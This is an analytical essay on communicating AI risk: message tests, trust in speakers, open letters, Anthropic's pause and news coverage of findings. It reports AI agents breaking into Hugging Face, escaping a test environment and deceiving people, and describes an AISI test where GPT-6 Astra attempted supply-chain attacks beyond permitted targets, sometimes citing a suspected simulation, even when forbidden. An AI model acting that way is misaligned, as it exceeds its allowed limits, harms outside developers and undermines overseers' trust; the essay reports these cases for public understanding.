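The test measured what people said would move them to act, not whether they would act, whether a message was true, or whether it left them better informed. An alarmist message such as "AI will take your job by Christmas" might have scored higher than an accurate one. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a serious problem for a campaign that wants to use the winning theme to change the law.

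The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had an interest in finding a message that mobilises people, but no obvious interest in the extinction message doing worse than others. In a footnote, they say that early warnings of "mortal danger" had moved them, among others, to act.

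### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons, and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly for AI.

The first is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, people who think about their own death defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, and may reject the message that reminded them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the ranking, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve death and did better. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up the deaths of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots, so they did not avoid the subject of death in general. In the wider research on fear appeals, frightening messages are slightly more persuasive on average than milder ones.

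The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate things that grow by doubling. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months, it will reach 8 after one year and 512 after three. A person who expects it to keep rising by 7 a year will predict only 22 after three years. Someone who thinks this way may find rapid progress towards superintelligence unbelievable. However, people can also doubt such forecasts because they don't expect the doubling to continue, which isn't a bias, and the message test could not distinguish between these reasons.

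The third is a lack of personal reference, since people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. This fits the themes of jobs and children best, but not perfectly. People aged 65 and over were the most receptive to both themes, though many of them have no job to lose, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. These respondents may have been thinking of other people.

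A simpler explanation is that many people don't expect AI to cause extinction. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought existential harm would be about as serious as present harms if it happened, but less likely. But that can't be the only reason. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll in which 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, yet only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Some of those who think extinction is likely may feel there is nothing they can do.

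People may worry about losing control of AI as often as they worry about jobs and still find a message about jobs more compelling, so low scores need not mean low concern. For its earlier report *On the Razor's Edge*, Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing this survey among others, put concern about losing control of AI at about 60% too.

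The public may not see the same dangers as experts. According to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, people expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. That same year, several developers added safeguards to keep people from using their models to make biological weapons.

### Message tests after the Hugging Face break-in

The Seismic test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held just after the break-in. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious tested one script on conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July, and a revised script on 13 and 20 August.

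The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports that risks that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. This supports the idea that disbelief had been a large part of the problem.

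The comparison between the two scripts is weak evidence about how much the story mattered. Engagious publishes no group sizes or scores, and it did not assign people to the scripts at random. In August it also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Participants responded with references to The Terminator, 2001: A Space Odyssey and Star Trek.

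A larger change in belief doesn't always make the belief more accurate. The break-in is real evidence that AI agents can break rules, attack outsiders and deceive people, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, which would require far more capable systems and the failure of many attempts to stop them. Speakers who describe the break-in should explain this difference in strength, especially to people hearing about the break-in for the first time.

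National polls suggest that fear of extinction has grown among American liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence of growing concern in 2025, but that finding is now out of date for liberals.

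### Whether it is honest to lead with jobs or children

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with everyday concerns and use the support they win to get rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy became a single environmental agenda. They concede that the strategy could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots.

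When campaigners who mainly fear extinction talk only about present harms, whether they mislead people depends largely on whether those harms justify the policy. Suppose a campaigner asks parents to support independent testing of chatbots because some have encouraged children to harm themselves. If she believes that the harm is serious and that testing would reduce it, she has given them a good reason, although it isn't her main one. But if she asks for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful models and still talks only about self-harm, she is asking them to back an enormous policy for a reason that doesn't justify it, since much smaller measures could deal with that problem.

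A speaker can mislead people by what she leaves out. Parents who hear her talk for an hour about chatbots and children will reasonably assume this worries her most. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction, they have learned very little about how dangerous she thinks AI is.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects the indirect approach. In its 2024 communications strategy, it says it wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and gives three reasons for being blunt about why. It says that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give the public a "watered-down version", leaving a gap to fill; that audiences are tired of political messaging and know when someone is manipulating them; and that only the full message will motivate such drastic measures. A member of MIRI's staff writes in *Communications in Hard Mode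 (My new job at MIRI)* that the institute needs its words "to be understood to mean what they say". ControlAI, another campaign group, also puts extinction first.

MIRI's last reason is a good one for its own demands, because only a danger on the scale of extinction could justify halting a whole line of technology. It is less persuasive for modest policies, which people can support for several reasons. Participants in the first Engagious groups backed six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question's wording. The institute is an advocacy group, but a majority supported oversight even under the least popular wording, so campaigners may have less need to hide their reasons than they think.

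Popular wording can conceal disagreement, though. In the same poll, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. MIRI also asks for an "off-switch", meaning international controls that would let governments and laboratories halt dangerous AI development. A voter who wants one may instead be picturing a physical switch in a data centre.

A sincere warning can still be inaccurate. MIRI thinks it very unlikely that researchers will learn to make advanced AI safe in time to prevent human extinction. Most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest survey were far less pessimistic. MIRI may be right, but it would be alarmist to present its view as what most experts think. MIRI could say, "We expect this to kill everyone, but most researchers think that is much less likely."

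Neither side has shown that its approach produces better laws. MIRI admits that it is hard to measure how well its articles, podcasts and interviews work. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said a three-minute explanation of superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. That is encouraging for people who want to discuss the subject directly, but readers may overstate how much an article has just changed their minds, and their concern may not lead to legislation.

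A speaker can begin with present harms and still be open about extinction. The Engagious script began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then raised the possibility that AI itself could threaten humanity. The campaigner could do the same in two sentences: "Some chatbots have harmed children, and independent testing would catch some of those failures. I also want testing because I think more powerful systems could escape human control, which worries me even more." Parents who find the second reason far-fetched can still support testing because of the first, and they will know what else she hopes it will achieve.

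## Who gives the warning and whether they are believed

Parents who hear a campaigner warn about AI will also wonder who she is, who pays her and whether she knows the subject. They can't test a chatbot themselves, let alone a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so they have to decide how far to trust her.

### What makes a speaker credible

An ideal speaker knows the subject, is free to say what they think, and gains nothing from being believed. The psychologists Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) described two suspicions that listeners can have. One is that the speaker's background has distorted their view (knowledge bias), and the other is that the speaker knows the truth but won't tell it (reporting bias). A safety researcher who looks for dangerous AI behaviour all day invites the first suspicion, and a company head who is about to sell shares invites the second.

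People pay more attention when speakers argue against their own interests. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave people a convicted criminal's opinions about the courts. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker prosecutors but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being serious. An independent scientist would warn about it 60% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is six times as likely if the danger is serious, so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. A company head who enjoys the publicity would warn 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, so his warning raises the probability only to about 13%.

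A warning about AI from someone who may have motives other than concern about the danger is weak evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. It is a mistake to conclude from the warning that the danger is fake, unless that person would be more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear. The person's motives matter much less if they also publish test results that other people can check.

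Hardly anyone who warns about AI is an ideal speaker. Academics often understand the technology but can't examine unreleased models, and some receive grants to study the dangers. Company heads know what their unreleased models can do, but they have the most money at stake. Campaigners have no AI product to sell, but their groups would lose their donors if they stopped seeing a danger. Celebrities get attention but usually lack expertise.

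Employees know the models too, but they often own shares and may not be free to speak. In June 2024, current and former staff of two AI companies asked for protection from retaliation, saying that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal was good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

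### How AI experts responded to four texts

Expertise is hard to judge because many people who build AI, and can truthfully call themselves experts, have never studied its risks. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The safety researchers in the survey knew such ideas well but were slightly less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts.

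Field also tested whether experts respond differently to different warnings. He assigned each participant at random to read one of four texts:

- an essay by Stuart Russell, the textbook author who helped draft the 2015 research priorities
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a famous warning about several technologies by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
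- a news article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction, for comparison.

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but no text had a statistically significant effect. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

Field's survey was too small to show that warnings don't affect experts. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and only 87 of them got past the reading. That is roughly 22 people per text, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of half a point on its five-point scale. The texts differed in argument and tone as well as author, so the survey can't show whether Russell's did best because of his reputation. A better test would give everyone the same text and change only the name at the top.

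Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, because the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with it. The evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

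Among experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought those risks were overstated. A speaker who treats all of that 43% as opponents will lose some potential allies.

### Whom the public trusts

In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed. Similar shares, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts, doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. Gallup and Bentley University found the same year that 31% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023.

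Scientists are relatively well trusted. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers came first, with 50%, just ahead of the US military. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and found moderately high trust in scientists in general, averaging 3.62 out of 5.

These polls are only a rough guide to whose warnings people believe, because someone who distrusts AI companies may dismiss their warnings as marketing or may reason that things must be bad if even the companies admit it. Engagious' focus groups responded better to an account of the Hugging Face break-in than to company heads' warnings, perhaps because people could believe the account without trusting a company head.

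### Whether scientists lose trust by taking sides

Scientists often worry that asking for a particular policy will make them look biased. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this on 1,235 Americans, who each read about a fictional climate scientist and one of six statements he had supposedly posted on Facebook. Some statements only reported findings or described risks, and others called for action. His credibility was about the same for all of them except the one that called for more nuclear power plants.

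The particular policy the scientist recommended seems to have mattered more to his credibility than the fact that he recommended one. He lost no credibility when he asked for limits on emissions from coal power plants, which is just as specific as the policy that did reduce it. The result therefore doesn't show that scientists should recommend only action in general and avoid specific policies.

Taking sides in an election appears to be riskier. Zhang (2023) showed some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who saw this trusted the journal much less and were less willing to get COVID-19 information from it, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Neither experiment was about AI, but they suggest that an AI researcher could ask for independent testing, which most voters already support, without losing much credibility, and that calling for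 a ban or endorsing a candidate would be riskier.

### Four open letters

The 2015 open letter asked only for research. Later letters asked for more or described the danger more openly.

| Letter | Main claim | Request | Length | Signatories | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies are racing to build AI that nobody can reliably control | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Several paragraphs | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | Wide coverage, but no pause |
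| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | Make reducing it a global priority | 22 words | Hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Much harder to dismiss as a fringe view, though critics called it a distraction |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe | Prohibit it until there is scientific consensus and public support | 30 words | Over 50,000 at first, now more than 134,000 | Unusually broad political support, but not from the heads of the leading AI companies |
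| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated AI research may outrun people's ability to control it | US support for tools that could slow development | About 160 words | 1,134 at launch, all from AI companies | Support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and complaints that it was too mild |

Anyone could check whether the pause letter's request had been met, which made the letter easy to report on but also easy to call a failure six months later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it lacked technical detail, Timnit Gebru and others called it sensationalist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little. A request for research would have avoided most of these objections but put much less pressure on the companies.

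The extinction statement named the danger that the 2015 letter had left out, and its signatories included people building the technology. Getting their agreement meant leaving out any policy. A government could treat reducing the risk of extinction as a "global priority" by funding a few research grants or by shutting down an industry. The statement also listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without giving the likelihood of any of them, so readers could easily assume that the signatories thought the risks were similar.

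The superintelligence statement clearly calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" about its safety. Its supporters otherwise have little in common. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, they included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and right. The statement's weakness is that nobody has defined "broad scientific consensus". Researchers' estimates of the risk range from 0% to 100%, so the ban could last for decades. Some supporters may want that, but others may have imagined a short delay.

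### What the AI companies' employees asked for

"Pacing the Frontier" is the most interesting of the four because everyone who signed it worked for a company building advanced AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the signatories. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026).

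Employees at the biggest AI companies said there was "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond their ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless described their request as a call to slow development.

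The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter's mild wording was a good trade because fewer people would have signed a stronger one. He also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who accuses the employees of "softpedaling" and goes through the letter clause by clause. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compares this to engineers saying that a bridge could greatly improve commutes, when experts disagree about whether its chance of collapsing is 2–20% or over 90%.

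Soares is right that "not guaranteed" is a very mild way to describe a possible catastrophe, but his own summary leaves out the sceptics. A quarter of the respondents in AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, so it is misleading to say that experts disagree only about whether the risk is moderate or enormous.

The phrase "emerging risks" is ambiguous, as "potential pitfalls" was in the 2015 letter. Soares suspects that the public will think of recent break-ins, while some signatories mean the risk that AI could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it.

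Mowshowitz reproduces a launch-day count in which the letter's signatories made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. The letter therefore shows that many insiders were worried, including several chief scientists, but not that most were. In the copy of the launch-day list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous. They may have feared consequences at work, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

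That endorsement makes the letter more likely to succeed. It also makes the letter weaker as independent evidence, because an employee who signs with the boss's approval risks much less than Kokotajlo did. On the other hand, rival companies rarely agree that they may all need to slow down.

In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws used the same vocabulary to make a stronger claim than the employees, who had said only that society might need the option to pace AI. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe.

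A letter can also gain credibility by staying within its authors' expertise. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) describes a warning about the economic effects of AI that more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives published two weeks before "Pacing the Frontier". An economist's signature adds more credibility to a warning about jobs than to one about losing control of AI.

### The charge that companies profit from fear

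In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared AI to a real and mysterious creature in his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. A year later Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing" comments shortly before the company sold shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

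Critics say AI companies' frightening claims are advertising, because a model that could threaten humanity must be powerful enough to be worth paying for. They also accuse the companies of wanting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

You can test the second accusation by looking at which companies a particular rule would burden. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A law that applies only to large developers would do little to hurt start-ups. Lawfare also notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies.

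Other proposals look more self-serving. If every company slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. A crackdown could keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but it would also protect Anthropic's product from cheap copies. Outsiders can't tell a company's motive from a proposal that serves both safety and profit.

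It is also hard to say whether the warnings made money, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth if Amodei had kept quiet. After he called for a slowdown in September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the company's bankers might reduce its valuation or delay the share sale. Supporters said his long record of warnings should reassure investors. Anthropic went public on 19 November and was worth $2 trillion that day, but its value had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

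People who play down the risk can have interests too. Sacks made his career as a technology investor, and a calm public helps companies that want to avoid regulation. Anyone who doubts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should be equally skeptical of reassurance from people who would lose money if governments slowed AI down.

### Amodei's essays

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei asked people to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both believing that disaster is inevitable and thinking about risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He said some prominent voices in 2023 and 2024 had sounded like religion or science fiction and had demanded extreme action without enough evidence. But he thought the later enthusiasm for AI's opportunities ignored real threats. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we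 were in 2023".

This is good advice about tone, but the word "doomerism" covers both an error and a style. Someone who says doom is certain is overstating the evidence. Someone who gives a 60% chance of extinction in religious language may be off-putting, but you have to examine their reasons to know if they are wrong. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the label a slur and complains that Amodei presented himself as the sensible middle between two extremes. The complaint is partly fair, because being in the middle doesn't make an estimate accurate.

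By September Amodei wanted action he had not called for in January. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking a global agreement between governments.

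He also warned, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that within six to 12 months, powerful AI agents that don't follow human intentions could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is much more specific than the usual warnings about AI, since he said what might happen and by when. But like Hawking in 2014, he said only that it "could" happen, so if September 2027 passes without such an attack, he can say that he never called it likely.

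People's reactions depended heavily on what they thought of Amodei. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepted that anxiety about AI was rational but called that month's public conversation "absurd and irresponsible". Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposed slowdown, while President Trump rejected it. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese readers had some reason to believe this, since Amodei also wanted tighter restrictions on the chips China could buy.

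Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but thought nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also made a criticism that would be valid even if Amodei had no shares. He rejected Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank regulators, because regulators can impose serious penalties and the evaluators can't.

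On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. Amodei called the delays costly.

Holding back its products is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than an essay, because a company that only wanted publicity would have less reason to do so. But outsiders can't measure how much Anthropic loses by waiting, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* points out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends. Anthropic says it may extend the wait.

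Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does thought his accompanying essay was complacent. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Lifland may be too pessimistic, but Amodei's reassurance needs as much evidence as his warnings do, because an AI company benefits when people believe that careful companies can make AI safe.

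### Experts who think the warnings are wrong

Arguments about motives take attention away from what the experts disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast, and had two people check a sample. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly disagreed about what would happen in the future and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts. The guests on one podcast don't represent the whole field, but the finding suggests that a listener can learn more by asking a speaker for forecasts than by asking about their finances.

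Koçak and colleagues summarize Yann LeCun's argument that catastrophic risks are overstated. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and thinks these assistants will block attacks like a spam filter. He also argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology, and that advances will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99%, replies that a single failure could be final and that no complex software has ever stayed free of errors.

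LeCun and Yampolskiy both think that extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree largely about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for each view. People recovered from it, as LeCun would expect, but only after the agents had got past the safeguards meant to contain them.

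In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. They still want governments to strengthen defences against many kinds of failure, and they worry that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile.

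Their argument deserves an answer regardless of what people think of those who warn about AI. It is strongest for harms that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses, and it gives a good reason to doubt forecasts that predict a transformed economy from a test score. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment. A ten-year delay in adoption by a hospital or bank would not have prevented the break-in.

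## How news reports change research findings

Most people learn about AI research findings from news reports, and the reporter may have worked from a press release instead of the paper. The finding gets shorter at every step, until an editor fits it into a headline of about ten words, and the conditions of a test are easier to drop than its result. In 2015 the worst errors about the open letter were in the headlines, but in other cases the exaggeration starts much earlier.

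### Exaggeration in press releases

The best measurements of how news reports change research findings come from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers they described and any news stories that followed, 668 in all. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, if a paper reported that people who drink more wine get cancer more often, a release claiming that wine increases the risk of cancer would be exaggerated.

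| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Reporters added some exaggerations of their own, but fewer than scientists often assume. In the second row of the table, 92 stories followed exaggerated releases and 169 followed releases that were not exaggerated. At the rates in the table, about 75 stories in the first group and 30 in the second were exaggerated, so roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories followed exaggerated releases.

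Even these results are easy to exaggerate. For animal research, Sumner and his co-authors give an odds ratio of 56, which a reader could misread as meaning that exaggeration in the news was 56 times as likely after an exaggerated press release. The rates were 86% after an exaggerated release and 10% otherwise, so it was about nine times as likely.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. It found much the same pattern for causal claims and claims from animal research but none for advice, perhaps because it is hard to say when advice is exaggerated. For example, a press officer who adds "don't eat too much chocolate" to a release about a study of chocolate's benefits goes beyond the paper without exaggerating those benefits.

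Neither study found clear evidence that exaggeration wins more coverage, but I would not conclude that it never does. Exaggerated releases were covered slightly more often in all six comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get into the news. A press officer who exaggerates may therefore gain a little coverage, but is more likely to end up with a story that is wrong.

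### What AI news covers

In the available counts, existential threats make up a small share of news coverage of AI's harms, despite complaints that the press is obsessed with extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared reporting on AI's negative effects in six regions. Existential threats got the most emphasis in Europe and the Middle East, at only 9.0%. These figures predate the Hugging Face break-in. They also don't show how prominent each story was, and one front page about extinction may reach more people than 20 short items about biased software.

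A few publications can dominate a count of news articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) drew on 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts, of which 64% came from the United States and 17% from the United Kingdom. The Guardian published 38% of the British articles. Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider published about a quarter of the American ones, so apparent national opinion may partly reflect the interests of business readers.

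Neither study shows how much AI news is about risk, since both looked at articles about harm. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles from British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives and announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed a great deal.

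Pictures can mislead too. Dihal and Duarte's 2023 guide *Better Images of AI* advises editors against white humanoid robots, glowing brains and references to science fiction. This is good advice, because a picture of a metal skeleton gives readers the wrong idea of the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were programs with no bodies, so a photograph of a server room would have been more accurate.

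### Three ways to report one test

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the model simulated hacking exercises, each with a list of computers it was allowed to attack, to see whether it would attack anyone else. In 29.2% of runs it tried, without being asked, to slip harmful code into software that outsiders maintained. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would spread to everyone who installed the software. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

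An alarmist reporter could write: "OpenAI's latest AI attacks innocent software developers almost a third of the time, even when told not to."

A complacent one could write: "An AI model misbehaved in a made-up exercise after testers switched off its safeguards, and nobody was harmed."

An accurate version would be "In simulated hacking tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra tried to plant harmful code in outside software in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier model."

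The complacent sentence is true but misleading, because it leaves out how often the model did this and that the earlier model did it much less. It also makes switching off the safeguards sound like a trick, when AISI did so to find out how the model itself behaves without a filter blocking it.

The alarmist sentence leaves out more. These facts make the difference:

| Fact | What readers may think without it |
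|---|---|
| AISI simulated all the targets | The model attacked real developers |
| AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards | The public version does this just as often |
| AISI wrote scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour | 29% is the rate in ordinary use |
| AISI counted attempts that the simulated developer blocked | Every attempt succeeded |

The accurate sentence leaves out the last two facts, so the next sentence of the story should supply them.

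The phrase "even when told not to" needs particular care. In the main test, the instructions listed what the model could attack but did not explicitly forbid attacking anything else. Souly and her co-authors then added a line forbidding it and reran the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Those four are worrying because the instruction could hardly have been clearer, but they are 8% of runs, not 29%.

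AISI titled its post "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), left out the simulations and put the result from the stricter instructions first. But the article itself explained early on that the tests touched no live systems and that the safeguards were off, and it gave the rates for all three models AISI compared.

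It also reported the main limitation, that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Souly and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some runs ended before it had time to get further. The rate outside a simulation could be lower or higher than 29%.

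Reporters can also add things the researchers did not find. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* mentioned the simulation and the disabled safeguards but left out the percentages. It also said that OpenAI had suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI did so after its own tests of that model. The problem in those tests was similar, but AISI had tested a different model.

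OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6 Astra gives almost the opposite impression, describing the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". OpenAI's evidence included a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, while AISI used difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. A model could behave better in everyday work and worse under that kind of pressure, so a story that reports only one result will mislead readers.

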